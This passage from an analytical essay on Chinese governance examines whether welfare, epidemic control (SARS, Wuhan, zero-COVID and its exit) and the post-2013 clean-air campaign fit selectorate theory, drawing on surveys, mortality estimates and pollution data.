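If everyone exaggerated their trust equally, surveys could still show whether people who received more from the state trusted it more. Exaggeration becomes a serious problem if beneficiaries exaggerate more than others. Suppose 30% of people trust local officials whether or not they have a pension, but another 5% of those without one and 15% of those with one falsely claim to. In a survey, 35% of people without a pension and 45% of those with one would report trust, and the pension would seem to have raised trust by 10 points.

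Li, Lü and colleagues (2026), in *The shadow of social desirability bias*, looked for this problem by comparing two national surveys, using respondents from the same 74 city-level areas. In 2014 interviewers asked 14,368 people directly how far they trusted county or district officials. In 2015 another survey put the question to 12,156 people as a list experiment. Trust was 38% in the direct survey and 23% in the list experiment, although the 38% depends on where the researchers divided trust from distrust on a 0-to-10 scale.

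In the direct survey, people with health insurance, pension insurance or the new rural pension reported more trust in local officials. In the list experiment, the relationship was close to zero or negative for all three, and no estimate was statistically significant. People with higher household incomes trusted local officials less. These results cast doubt on the many studies that rely on direct questions, including the one by Dickson and colleagues.

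This comparison calls for caution because it uses different people, years and question wording, and because a list experiment can miss a small positive effect. But Li and colleagues also found that direct questions gave results similar to the list experiment's when analyzed with some methods designed to isolate cause and effect, such as following the same people over time. This makes the difference less likely to come only from the surveys' design.

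The welfare results concern local officials, which is their most important limitation as evidence about performance legitimacy. Earlier research found that people tend to credit the central government for new social policies, so rural pensions could raise approval of Beijing without raising approval of county officials. Li and colleagues also examined trust in the central government, but they studied its links with personality and traditional values, not with welfare. It is still unknown whether pensions raise sincere support for the central government.

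Even clear evidence on whether pensions win public approval would not show why leaders fund them. Leaders may expect a pension to win approval and be wrong, or they may fund it for economic reasons and gain approval as a side effect.

### Slower growth and more protests

China's slowdown offers a rough test of both motives. The official growth rate was about 5% in 2025, half the average of the 2000s. Truex reports growing dissatisfaction with the economy and concern about fairness. A government that relies on performance should spend more on welfare if rising incomes win less approval than before, and one that fears unrest should do so if protests increase.

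Protests seem to have increased. The China Dissent Monitor, run by the American organisation Freedom House, recorded nearly 1,400 protests and other acts of dissent in the third quarter of 2025, roughly 45% more than a year earlier. Part of the rise may be due to better detection, since the monitor depends heavily on posts that its researchers find before censors remove them. Most protests are local disputes over matters such as unpaid wages or unfinished flats, unlike the November 2022 protests against COVID-19 controls, which spread across many cities.

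The minimum farmers' pension nevertheless rose by only 20 yuan a month in each of 2025 and 2026. The government was evidently not worried enough about rural opinion to pay much more. Fear of protest explains these small increases better than the pursuit of approval does, because the protesters were workers and homebuyers, and officials could settle their disputes case by case without giving old farmers anything. But if farmers were not the ones protesting, fear of protest does little to explain why they have a pension at all.

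## SARS and COVID-19

Fear of protest shaped how Chinese officials handled two epidemics, though it explains little about farmers' pensions. Officials hid the early spread of SARS in 2003 and of COVID-19 in January 2020, partly to avoid public alarm. The state then contained both diseases, and it held back COVID-19 for longer than most governments did. Protests in November 2022 helped to end nearly three years of strict COVID controls. Containing an epidemic is a public good in the strict sense because a ruler cannot limit the benefit to his supporters.

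### SARS, 2002–2003

The first known case of SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a new coronavirus, occurred in Foshan, Guangdong province, on 16 November 2002. Guangdong informed the central government on 8 February 2003, according to *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy*, although health ministry experts had already reached the province on 20 January.

According to the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), the experts' report went to the provincial health bureau on 27 January marked "top secret", and for three days nobody with the authority to open it was available. The bureau then sent hospitals a bulletin, but most staff were away for the New Year holiday. An outbreak was legally a state secret until the ministry announced it, so doctors and journalists who spoke about it risked punishment. Guangdong admitted to 305 cases on 11 February, after text messages about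 a "deadly flu" spread through the provincial capital. Twelve days later, the province's propaganda bureau stopped the news coverage again, shortly before the National People's Congress met to install a new government.

Guangdong's health officials could not discuss a secret report on the outbreak with other provinces, so doctors in Beijing knew little about the disease when a military hospital there admitted its first SARS patient on 2 March. Military hospitals withheld their figures from the health ministry until mid-April, and the city government hid the scale of the outbreak from the party's leaders. On 2 April a cabinet meeting declared SARS under effective control. The health minister then told reporters that Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, knew of about 60 cases in one hospital. Two television stations did not use the letter he sent them, but *Time*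 magazine published his account on 9 April.

The government changed course within two weeks. *The evolution logic and optimisation strategies of China's emergency management system* reports that it made SARS a notifiable disease on 13 April and that the Politburo Standing Committee held a special session four days later. On 20 April the party dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and the city's official count rose from 37 cases to 339. Beijing built a 1,000-bed hospital in about a week, closed its schools and quarantined roughly 30,000 people. By late June China had the disease under control, after more than 5,300 infections and 349 deaths.

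China's months of secrecy about SARS did less damage than they might have because patients are most infectious once they are seriously ill, when hospitals can find and isolate them. People with COVID-19, by contrast, can infect others before they feel sick.

### A warning system that local leaders could bypass

After SARS, the government spent 730 million yuan on an online system to send hospital reports to the national disease control centre, the China CDC, according to a former deputy director in the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*. The system began operating in January 2004. In 2013 the health minister told the legislature that the average reporting time had fallen from five days to four hours (quoted in The Regulatory Review's *The Delayed Response in Wuhan Reveals Legal Holes* (2020)). In 2019 the government rehearsed its response to an imported outbreak, and the head of the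 China CDC said he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again.

A second reform worked against the first. Lv, Luo and Duckett explain in *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses* (2021) that a 2007 law put local governments in charge of every health emergency below the most serious of four levels. These governments decided how serious an outbreak was and when to warn the public. The China CDC ran the reporting system but could not order a hospital to use it. A city health official therefore answered to both the city's leaders, who controlled his career and could give him binding orders, and the national health authorities, who could only advise him.

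### Wuhan, December 2019 to April 2020

When doctors in Wuhan began to see an unfamiliar pneumonia in December 2019, their hospitals reported it to the local disease control centre by telephone. On 30 December the city's health commission told hospitals to report their cases to it by email. The head of the China CDC learned of the outbreak that day from social media. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues online, and he later died of the disease.

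In early January, Wuhan hospitals needed approval from the city and provincial health commissions to enter a case in the national system. The city also confirmed cases only in patients who had been exposed to the Huanan seafood market, a condition it had added to the national criteria. It reported no new cases between 5 and 17 January. The city legislature met from 6 to 10 January, and the provincial legislature from 11 to 17 January. On 15 January the national health minister suggested limits on large gatherings, but three days later a model neighbourhood in Wuhan held its annual New Year banquet.

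Local concealment was only part of the problem. Dali Yang notes in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (2026) that laboratories in several cities had sequenced the virus by the turn of the year and that national laboratories were studying it by 3 January. Officials and experts at several levels assumed that people were catching it from animals at the market and gave too little weight to signs of spread between people. Xi Jinping later said that he had given instructions about the outbreak on 7 January, but the public learned only on 20 January that the virus spread from person to person. Research described in the NZ Herald, and co-written by an employee of Wuhan's disease control centre, found that control measures a week earlier could have cut infections by two thirds.

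The government responded very quickly after 20 January. It sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, on 23 January and kept it closed until 8 April. It built two hospitals in under two weeks and sent in about 42,000 medical workers from other provinces. By May China was recording few new infections, and its official toll was about 4,600 deaths. That figure is probably too low, since Wuhan raised its count by half in April. For most of the next two years, most Chinese people lived fairly normally, and the economy recovered sooner than those of other large countries.

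### The dispute over the virus's origin

Scientists have not settled where SARS-CoV-2 came from. A World Health Organization (WHO) advisory group concluded in June 2025 that the weight of available evidence suggests it passed to humans from animals, either directly from bats or through another species (WHO 2025). The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, as CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reports. The US Central Intelligence Agency considers an accident more likely, but with low confidence. China's government rejects the laboratory hypothesis and says it has shared its data openly. The WHO says China has not provided hundreds of early genetic sequences it requested, or details about animals sold in Wuhan's markets and safety conditions in the city's laboratories.

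### Zero-COVID and Omicron

China's policy after Wuhan, known as zero-COVID, was to find every outbreak through mass testing and stop it with quarantine and local lockdowns. Its success depended on how easily the virus spread. If each infected person would infect R others in a population without immunity or controls, an outbreak shrinks only when controls prevent more than

1 − 1/R

of infections. The South China Morning Post gives R as 3.2 for the Delta variant in Guangzhou in 2021 and 8.2 for the Omicron variant in Tianjin in early 2022, so the controls had to prevent 69% of infections in the first outbreak and 88% in the second. Measures that prevented 80% would have ended the Guangzhou outbreak, but each Omicron case would still have infected 1.6 people. By late 2022 state media were giving values between 10 and 18, which require controls that prevent 90–94%.

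The government responded to Omicron with longer and wider lockdowns. Shanghai, with about 25 million people, spent roughly two months under lockdown in spring 2022, and many residents ran short of food. National economic growth fell to 0.4% in the second quarter, according to The Star's *Why China's zero-Covid U-turn has cast a long shadow* (2023).

Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, estimates that zero-COVID directly cost the state about 229 billion yuan in 2022. Health spending rose by nearly 18% that year, while spending on education, science and technology, social insurance and transport rose by an average of 5.7%, and he attributes the difference to the policy. Another year of mass testing and quarantine centres would have cost about 700 billion yuan, slightly more than a year of subsidies for residents' health insurance. Neither estimate includes lost wages or the deaths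 of people who could not reach a hospital for other illnesses. HKUST's *China's zero-Covid policy, botched reopening will puzzle historians for years to come* lists those deaths among the harms that researchers still have to count.

### The end of zero-COVID

On 24 November 2022 an apartment fire killed ten people in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, which had been under lockdown for more than three months. Many Chinese people believed barriers had kept the victims from escaping. Over the next few days tens of thousands protested in major cities and on some 75 university campuses, according to Asia Times' *How China fell into its zero-Covid trap* (2022). A few called for Xi to resign. On 30 November the vice-premier in charge of the pandemic response spoke of a "new situation", and on 7 December the government dropped most of its testing, lockdown and health code rules.

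The three main explanations for this reversal are the protests, the virus and the state of public finances. Pei gives most weight to the last two. Reported infections had doubled in the week after 28 October and kept rising while the controls were still in force. Local governments paid for most of the testing, and their land and related income had fallen by nearly 27% in the first eight months of the year. He considers the protests secondary because the crowds were unorganised and the police could have dispersed them. In the South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*, Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a party newspaper, calls the protests a major factor.

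The order of events helps separate these explanations. The Standing Committee had already begun to relax the rules slightly before the protests, approving twenty measures on 10 November. On 22 November the cabinet's pandemic task force still promised that zero-COVID would stay, but eight days later the policy was visibly ending. Neither the virus nor local budgets changed much in those eight days, whereas the protests began and spread. The protests therefore best explain the timing and abruptness of the exit, while Omicron and the cost explain why the government had little to gain by keeping the policy.

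RANE's *What China's Zero-COVID U-Turn Means for Xi's Future* (2023) attributes the speed of the reversal to the death of Jiang Zemin, a former general secretary, because mourning for him could have revived the protests. But Jiang died on 30 November, the same day as the vice-premier's speech. Pei infers from a security meeting on 28 November and a district government's press release that the Standing Committee had probably made the decision on 27 November. His evidence is indirect, but if he is right, Jiang's death can at most have sped up a reversal already decided on.

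China's exit from zero-COVID is one of the few cases in which people outside the winning coalition visibly changed national policy within days. It fits the idea of a revolution constraint, but the concession was unusually cheap. Ending lockdowns saved the state money and revived the economy, which gave leaders reasons to act that they would not have for increasing pensions.

### Deaths after the exit

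The virus infected about nine in ten people in mainland China in the winter of 2022–23, by official estimates. The government reported about 81,000 COVID deaths up to 30 January 2023, but counted only those in hospitals. It has not released the monthly death records needed to establish the true number, so researchers have had to estimate excess deaths, or deaths above the number normally expected. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID policy* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews these estimates.

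The methods are ingenious but rough. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2023) used the number of internet searches for terms related to funerals and mourning. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao and colleagues, 2023) combined search data with obituaries from three universities. *Excess deaths in China during SARS-CoV-2 viral waves in 2022–2023* (Jha, Brown and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 8,004 adults about deaths in their families. Raphson and Lipsitch (2024) used the obituaries of academics and engineers. *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023) simulated the epidemic and counted only deaths from COVID-19 itself.

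| Researchers | Population and period | Deaths | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Li and Yin | Everyone, December–February | 0.71 million excess | None reported in the review |
| Raphson and Lipsitch | City dwellers, December–January | 0.92 million excess | 0.43–1.45 million |
| Jha and colleagues | Everyone, December–January | 1.35 million excess | None reported in the review |
| Xiao and colleagues | Aged 30 and over, December–January | 1.87 million excess | 0.71–4.43 million |
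| Du and colleagues | Everyone, December–February | 1.41 million from COVID-19 | 1.14–1.73 million |

Fung and colleagues rate all four studies of excess deaths as having a high risk of bias. They have more confidence in two studies of official registers from parts of Shanghai, where deaths were more than two and a half times the expected number, but Shanghai may not be typical. One group applied death rates from Hong Kong and South Korea and estimated only 153,000–249,000 COVID deaths. The toll was probably around a million or more, and the official figure is almost certainly much too low.

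Most of the dead were old, and many were poorly protected. Two doses of CoronaVac, one of the main Chinese vaccines, reduced deaths among people over 80 by about 55%, and a third dose protected them much better. The Hindu reports that 12 million people over 80 had not received three doses in November 2022. The true number was probably above 20 million, since official figures showed that only 40% of the age group had received a booster. The government never approved the more effective foreign mRNA vaccines for its own citizens. It had plenty of warning, because Omicron had killed about 9,000 people in Hong Kong in the spring of 2022, most of them old and not fully vaccinated.

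### How China compares

Whether China did well overall depends partly on the years before the exit. Huang, Li and Yin estimate that 1.48 million fewer people than expected died between January 2020 and November 2022, which would leave China with 767,000 fewer deaths than expected even after the exit wave. *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China* cites Liu (2023), who instead found more than four million excess deaths by the end of 2022. Liu's baseline is the average for 2015–2019, so it probably counts many deaths from population ageing as excess. The official totals suggest something in between, since annual deaths rose only from about 10 million in 2019 to 10.4 million in 2022.

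If deaths before the exit were close to normal, the estimates of excess deaths in the table amount to 50 to 130 per 100,000 people for the whole pandemic. The WHO's 2022 estimates, which cover only 2020 and 2021, imply about 280 per 100,000 in the United States, 340 in India and more than 700 in Russia. India's government disputes the estimate for India. China would reach the American level only at the top of Xiao and colleagues' margin of error.

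Some democracies did better than China. New Zealand kept the virus out, vaccinated nearly all its older people and abandoned elimination in late 2021, and its total deaths over the pandemic were close to normal. Among autocracies, Vietnam gave up its zero-COVID policy at about the same time and has reported roughly 45 COVID deaths per 100,000, though its count is surely incomplete. Russia had one of the worst records, while China did much better than the United States, so the size of a government's winning coalition seems to have been a poor predictor of its country's death rate.

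### Slow to warn, fast to act, slow to change

The incentives that delayed the warning in Wuhan also produced the fast lockdown and the unprepared exit from zero-COVID. Until Beijing takes a position, a local official who announces an outbreak endangers the growth and stability on which his superiors judge him, and he may be wrong. Once Beijing declares the disease a priority, he endangers his career by letting it spread. He can then set aside routine work and call on every hospital, employer and neighbourhood committee, as in other cases of campaign-style governance.

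In 2022 the priority was zero-COVID itself. Xi told the Standing Committee in March that officials who lost control of the virus would be punished, and in May that the party must struggle against anyone who questioned the policy. Pei argues that stocking up on fever medicine or adding hospital beds would have looked like disloyalty. Pharmacies in Beijing ran out of medicine within days of the policy's end. The Asia Society's *Breaking the Chains* points out that pride also made the policy hard to drop, since the government had presented its low death toll as proof that its system was better than America's.

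The political calendar made each delay worse. Officials kept quiet about SARS before the national legislature met in 2003, and about COVID-19 while Hubei's legislatures met in 2020. In 2022 the leadership wanted to avoid any loss of control before the party congress that gave Xi his third term.

Many elected governments also reacted slowly in February 2020, though they had far more information than Wuhan's doctors had in December. Some hesitation is normal when a disease is new and closing a city is expensive. The Chinese delays differ because officials punished people who tried to share what was known. The delays also expose a weakness in Bueno de Mesquita and Downs's distinction between coordination goods and other public goods. A doctor's freedom to post a warning online helps people organise, but it is also part of disease control. The leaders lost information they needed, as they had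 with the false harvest reports before the famine.

China has since tried to repair the warning system without loosening political control. Yang describes a national disease control administration created in 2021 and two laws that took effect in late 2025. The laws allow the strictest measures against a disease whose cause is still unknown and protect people who report outbreaks in good faith. Since February 2026 the government has also offered rewards to the first person or institution to report a major outbreak. Yang expects China to handle the next new disease better than it handled COVID-19 in Wuhan. But he doubts that the reforms have made it safe for officials to report bad news to their superiors in the first days of an outbreak, because local party leaders still have authority over those officials.

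### Did containment protect the elite?

A virus can infect a Politburo member as easily as a farmer, and most of China's leaders are old enough for COVID-19 to be dangerous to them. Selectorate theory could therefore explain containment as a policy the winning coalition adopted to protect itself, with protection of the public as a side effect.

The elite had cheaper ways to protect themselves, however. If the winning coalition consists of 5,000 senior officials and generals, the extra health spending of 2022 comes to about 46 million yuan each. Private doctors, frequent tests for their staff and a few months of isolation would have cost far less. The leaders took such precautions, and Xi did not travel abroad between January 2020 and September 2022. Danger to the elite did not produce prompt warnings in 2003 either. SARS was spreading in the capital's military hospitals for weeks before the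 leadership acted. In December 2022 the leaders let the virus spread when it was certain to reach their own families and colleagues. So many eminent engineers died that winter that Raphson and Lipsitch could estimate the national toll from the engineers' obituaries.

Revenue better explains the first two years. The lockdown of Wuhan was expensive, but it let the rest of the country go back to work within months. Containment in 2020 and 2021 therefore probably paid for itself, which makes it only a weak anomaly for selectorate theory. Zero-COVID in 2022 is harder to explain by revenue, because it reduced output and drained local budgets while mainly protecting old people. Even then, the coalition gave up less than the national loss suggests. The government paid for tests and quarantine centres but gave households little cash, so workers and small businesses bore much of the cost of the lockdowns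 in lost income.

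## The campaign against air pollution after 2013

The Chinese government's campaign against smog began in 2013 and is still going on, whereas zero-COVID lasted less than three years. Clean air, like epidemic containment, is a public good in the strict sense. The campaign forced many factories to close, so local governments lost tax revenue and workers lost jobs.

### The smog of January 2013

PM2.5 consists of particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to pass from the lungs into the blood. On 12 January 2013 the US embassy's monitor in Beijing measured 886 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre of air (µg/m³). China's limit for the annual average was 35. Smog covered much of northern China for most of that month.

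The embassy had published hourly PM2.5 readings since 2008, while the city's reports left PM2.5 out. Beijing had also stopped publishing yearly averages for individual monitoring stations after 1998, according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news organisation. Chinese officials objected to the embassy's readings, but by 2011 many residents were comparing them with the city's more favourable figures and demanding better data. The government added PM2.5 to its air standards in 2012. In January 2013, as the smog arrived, 74 cities began publishing measurements in real time. Their PM2.5 levels averaged 72 µg/m³ that year, and only three cities met the limit.

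In September 2013 the State Council issued an Action Plan with targets for 2017. The region around Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei province had to cut PM2.5 by 25%, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai by 20% and the Pearl River Delta around Guangzhou by 15%. A plan from late 2012 had set these regions a target of only 6% by 2015. The government had therefore started to act before the smog, but became far more ambitious after it. In 2014 Premier Li Keqiang declared a "war against pollution", according to AQLI's *China's air quality policies have swiftly reduced pollution, improved life expectancy* (2025).

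### How much cleaner the air became

The Air Quality Life Index (AQLI), a University of Chicago project, estimates pollution from satellite data, so Chinese officials cannot influence its figures directly. The table compares the results in AQLI's *China Fact Sheet* (2025) with three Chinese estimates. The official national figures come from CCTV News, and the official Beijing figures come from Zhao (2026), *China's clean-air drive delivers $6.67 trillion in health benefits*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Tian (2026) reports the third estimate, by Peking University and the organisation Clean Air Asia.

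| Estimate of PM2.5, µg/m³ | Earlier level | Later level | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official national average | About 68 in 2013 | 28 in 2025 | 59% |
| Peking University, weighted by population | 64.4 in 2013 | 27.4 in 2025 | 57% |
| AQLI, weighted by population | About 46 in 2014 | About 27 in 2023 | 41% |
| Official average for Beijing | 89.5 in 2013 | 27 in 2025 | 70% |

The official level for 2013 is calculated from the reported fall, and the AQLI levels are calculated from its estimates of life expectancy. AQLI shows a smaller fall partly because it covers a shorter period and leaves out natural dust. It also shows that pollution rose 3% in 2023, the first rise since 2014. Even so, satellite and ground-station data both show a very large improvement.

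AQLI assumes that each additional 10 µg/m³ of PM2.5, breathed over many years, shortens life by 0.98 years:

change in life expectancy (years) = −0.098 × change in PM2.5.

In Beijing, where PM2.5 fell by about 39 µg/m³ between 2014 and 2023, this gives a gain of 3.8 years of life expectancy. The average gain across China is 1.8 years, if the air stays this clean. The figure of 0.98 years per 10 µg/m³ comes from studies comparing people on either side of the Huai River, because the state had long provided free coal heating only north of it. Gelman and Zelizer (2015) criticised the first of these studies for relying too heavily on the particular curve fitted to its data.

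The straight-line formula may also overstate the gain. Many researchers think that harm rises more slowly at high concentrations, so cleaning very dirty air saves fewer lives per microgram removed. This may help explain why the Peking University team found that adults' health risk from long-term exposure had fallen by only 27% when exposure had fallen by 57%.

### Targets, coal limits and closures

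The central government divided the Action Plan's goals among the provinces, which passed them down to cities, and PM2.5 levels became a binding target in the evaluation of local officials. Together, Beijing, Tianjin, Hebei and Shandong had to burn 83 million tonnes less coal in 2017 than in 2012. Power stations and steelworks had to meet stricter emission standards, and cities replaced small coal boilers.

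From 2016 the central government also sent inspection teams to the provinces, usually for about a month. The teams took complaints from residents and questioned local leaders. By the end of 2017 they had visited every province, and the authorities had disciplined more than 18,000 officials as a result.

Pressure from the central government could lead cities to take drastic action. Denise van der Kamp's *Clean Air at What Cost?* (2023) describes how Linyi, a city in Shandong, responded after the environment ministry summoned its mayor in February 2015. Five days later the city ordered 57 of its largest factories to stop production. It cut off electricity to a whole industrial park at midnight, including factories that inspectors had found to be obeying the law, and later told 412 more factories to produce less. A senior local official estimated that the measures eliminated 60,000 jobs and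 caused defaults on 100 billion yuan of loans. PM2.5 fell by 25% between January and May, although the end of winter may explain some of the fall.

Van der Kamp calls this "blunt force regulation", in which the state applies crude restrictions to everyone, uses coercion to get immediate results and does not explain why it chose particular firms. Between 2010 and 2015, 269 of China's 287 prefecture-level cities made factories in heavily polluting industries halt or reduce production. She finds that these measures reduced pollution more than conventional regulation did.

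Zhang and colleagues (2019) give conventional regulation more credit. Using a model of emissions and weather, they estimated that average exposure to PM2.5 fell by about 20 µg/m³ between 2013 and 2017. Stricter industrial standards accounted for 6.6 of this, better boilers for 4.4, and the closure of outdated factories for 2.8. Much of the improvement seems to have come from equipment that kept working after inspections ended, although the two findings cover different years and fear of closure may have persuaded some owners to install filters.

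Who paid for the clean-up matters for selectorate theory. Zhao puts spending on it in 2020–2025 at 576.1 billion yuan, less than 0.1% of GDP a year. Factory owners, banks and laid-off workers bore much of the remaining cost, and most of them were outside any plausible winning coalition. But local officials lost revenue and favours from factory owners, so some of the political elite had to make a real sacrifice. Zhao also reports an estimate of 44.8 trillion yuan in health benefits, but a ruler cannot tax most of the value that economists place on a longer life.

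### Automatic monitors

Pollution targets are of little use if officials can falsify the data. From 2000, large cities published a daily air pollution index, which the central government considered when evaluating local leaders. In *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*, Chen, Jin and colleagues explain that a day counted as a "blue sky day" if it scored 100 or less, and that from 2003 a city needed 80% blue sky days to qualify for a national award. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) found suspicious gaps in the 2001 to 2010 data around the score of 100 in about half the cities.

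After 2012 the government installed monitors that send readings to Beijing automatically. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported levels of PM10, which includes coarser particles than PM2.5, just before and after each city's monitoring became automatic. Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Actual pollution should not have changed suddenly at the switch, so the jump suggests earlier under-reporting. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the switch, so the earlier figures had probably led them to protect themselves too little.

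A 35% jump in reported pollution means that cities had been reporting about 74 units for every 100 in the air. If a city cut its true level from 100 to 80 as the monitors arrived, its reported level would still have risen from 74 to 80. Comparisons that start from the old figures therefore understate the campaign's success.

The study covers 654 stations in 123 cities. According to the American Economic Association, the estimated jump was positive in more than 70% of the cities but statistically significant in only 33 cities. Greenstone et al. found more under-reporting in poorer and dirtier cities, where officials had more to hide.

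Automatic monitors did not end cheating. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an blocked a monitor's air intake with cotton gauze, and in 2018 a court convicted 16 people in Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi province, of repeatedly tampering with six stations. In four of the five cities with American monitors, local stations also tended to report less PM2.5 than the American ones when pollution was high. Such cheating could exaggerate the improvement in particular cities, but it cannot explain the fall that satellites recorded.

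### Why China governs by campaign

In campaign-style governance, leaders suspend routine administration to mobilise officials and resources for one urgent goal. The poverty campaign and zero-COVID also worked this way. Sebastian Heilmann and Elizabeth Perry, in *Mao's Invisible Hand* (2011), trace the practice to the Communist Party's years of revolution and guerrilla war, when scattered commanders received a general aim and had to improvise the means. After 1949 the party kept setting goals while leaving the rules vague, which lets it respond quickly to emergencies. Mao's campaigns mobilised the masses, while more recent ones mainly mobilise officials.

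The sociologist Zhou Xueguang (2012) explains why a state with millions of trained administrators still needs campaigns. Beijing makes uniform policies for a very varied country, so it has to let local officials adapt them. Some use this freedom to protect polluting factories, and Beijing cannot easily tell sensible adaptation from evasion through routine supervision. A campaign interrupts the routine and forces officials to comply. But the leadership cannot give every problem this much attention for long. Once it turns to something else, officials start evading the policies again, and eventually it launches another campaign.

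Van der Kamp argues that leaders use crude methods because compliance with them is easier to check. Finding out whether hundreds of factories are using their filters properly takes skilled inspectors, whom local officials may mislead, while anyone can see whether a factory has shut. In *Clean Air at What Cost?* (Made in China Journal, 2023), she says leaders use such measures especially after long failures to control pollution.

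If the state closes clean and dirty factories alike, their owners have little reason to pay for cleaner equipment. Van der Kamp also found that months after inspectors left, local officials often went back to protecting polluters, and pollution returned to its earlier level. Pollution still fell nationally, so these relapses must have been smaller or less common than the lasting improvements.

### The winter of 2017

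The Action Plan's deadline was the end of 2017, and Beijing was still well above its target of about 60 µg/m³. Millions of households in the surrounding villages heated with coal stoves, which have no filters. The central government told 28 northern cities to replace the stoves of more than three million households with gas or electric heating before winter. Officials competed to exceed their quotas. Hebei planned to convert 1.8 million households and converted about 2.5 million.

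Gas supplies could not keep up with demand. Some villages had given up their stoves before workers connected the pipes, and others had pipes but too little gas. Hebei declared a gas shortage in late November. In Hebei's Quyang county, schoolchildren had lessons outside in the sun because their classrooms were colder. On 4 December the environment ministry told the cities to let people burn coal wherever the new heating was not ready.

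Beijing's average PM2.5 level for the year was 58 µg/m³, just within the target. The city's PM2.5 fell by 54% in the last quarter, and the average for 74 Chinese cities had fallen by 35% since 2013, according to Greenpeace figures in ChinaFile's *Are China's Blue Skies Here to Stay?* (2018). Strong winds contributed to the improvement that winter. Air quality worsened in some places where polluting industries had moved.

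An ordinary programme might have taken several years to replace as many stoves, but it would have left time to check the gas supply. Officials removed stoves to meet a quota, and cold houses did their careers little harm until newspapers reported them. Poor villagers thus bore part of the burden of cleaner air in the capital. The government subsidised the new heating, but many families still found gas much more expensive than coal.

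### Why the government acted in 2013

China's leaders had breathed Beijing's dirty air for years before 2013, so their own exposure cannot explain why the campaign began then. They could also protect themselves privately. In 2011 a manufacturer advertised that it had supplied more than 200 air purifiers to the leadership's compound. The leaders' exposure may help explain why the strictest rules applied around the capital, though that region was also among the most polluted.

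Public information changed much more in the years before 2013. Residents had often taken smog for fog, but with hourly readings they could see how dangerous it was and compare their city with others. Van der Kamp notes that pollution had provoked protests among wealthy, well-connected city dwellers, whose support the leaders need and whom they are reluctant to repress. These people have no say in choosing the general secretary, so their influence looks more like a form of the revolution constraint, though a defender of selectorate theory might count them as part of the coalition. Xi Jinping had also taken office only two months before the smog, and could treat it as a problem inherited from his predecessors.

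The government's response to *Under the Dome*, a 2015 documentary about smog by the journalist Chai Jing, supports this explanation. More than 100 million people watched it online within days, and censors removed it within about a week. The government kept cleaning the air while restricting the public debate that had helped make smog a priority. This behaviour fits well with Bueno de Mesquita and Downs's distinction between coordination goods and other public goods.

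Industrial policy is another possible motive, but probably not the main one. China did have too many steel and cement plants, and closing some raised prices for the rest, many of them state-owned. But *Blunt Force Regulation and Bureaucratic Control*, a chapter of van der Kamp's book, traces one crackdown in southern China and finds that reducing overcapacity does not explain it. Cities that mainly wanted to remove surplus capacity would also have been unlikely to close factories that obeyed the rules and then let them resume production months later.

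Economic change matters more for recent years. Dialogue Earth's *China's air pollution control enters 'deep water' phase* links the 21% fall in PM2.5 between 2020 and 2025 to the property slump and the growth of clean energy as well as to pollution controls. Cement output fell by 6.9% in 2025 alone. Any improvement caused by the property slump was not a sacrifice by the winning coalition.

### Soil and groundwater

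The government was slower to act on pollution that people could not see. In early 2013 the environment ministry refused to release a national soil survey, calling it a state secret. In the summary it published in 2014, 19% of farmland samples exceeded pollution limits, often because of cadmium, a toxic metal that rice absorbs. An action plan for soil followed in 2016, nearly three years after the one for air.

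The new five-year environmental plan sets binding targets for the indicators that people feel most directly, including PM2.5 and the share of good-quality surface water, according to China.com.cn's report on the 2030 PM2.5 target (2026). For soil, the environment minister spoke of preventing pollution at its source and cleaning up 80,000 villages.

Soil is also harder to clean than air. PM2.5 falls within days when factories close, whereas cadmium can stay in a field for decades, so slow progress on soil does not prove that leaders care less about it. Rivers are a better comparison because their pollution is visible but mostly affects people far from the leadership. The official share of surface water in good condition was about 66% in 2015, and the State Council of China (2026) put it at 91.4% in 2025. So visibility and ease of measurement seem to matter more than whether the elite is exposed.

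### Smaller ambitions for 2030

In March 2026 the government lowered the annual limit for PM2.5 from 35 to 30 µg/m³, and will lower it again to 25 in 2031. The national target for 2030 is much less demanding. The minister described it as a 10% cut, from 30 to 27 µg/m³, but the average in 2025 was already 28. Qin and Chien (2026) point out in *China H1 2026 Air quality review* that only about 4% remains to be cut. The region around Beijing still has to achieve a 15% cut. CCTV News reports that the ministry is drafting a fourth national action plan.

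The decline in pollution has already slowed, from about 3.1 µg/m³ a year before 2023 to about 1 since then. In the first nine months of 2026 the national average fell by 3.9%, but the average in and around Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei rose by 12.1%, according to official data reported by United Daily News (2026). Qin and Chien attribute the northern rebound in the first half of the year mainly to the weather. Caixin (2026) reported that smog alerts covered 38 cities in November.

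Officials still concentrate on the pollutants that count toward their performance evaluations. Emissions of volatile organic compounds, which help form both PM2.5 and ozone, rose by 7.9% between 2020 and 2024, and the new plan has no target for ozone concentrations. Tsinghua University's *When the New National Standards Meet the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) finds that coarser particles increased in 2025 while PM2.5 fell.

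By AQLI's estimate, PM2.5 at its 2023 level still shortens the average Chinese resident's life by 2.2 years compared with air that meets the World Health Organization's guideline of 5 µg/m³. That is more than the 1.8 years gained since 2014. But most of the remaining pollution is too thin to see, so it is less likely to anger city residents.

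## Nuclear plants, laboratories and workplace accidents

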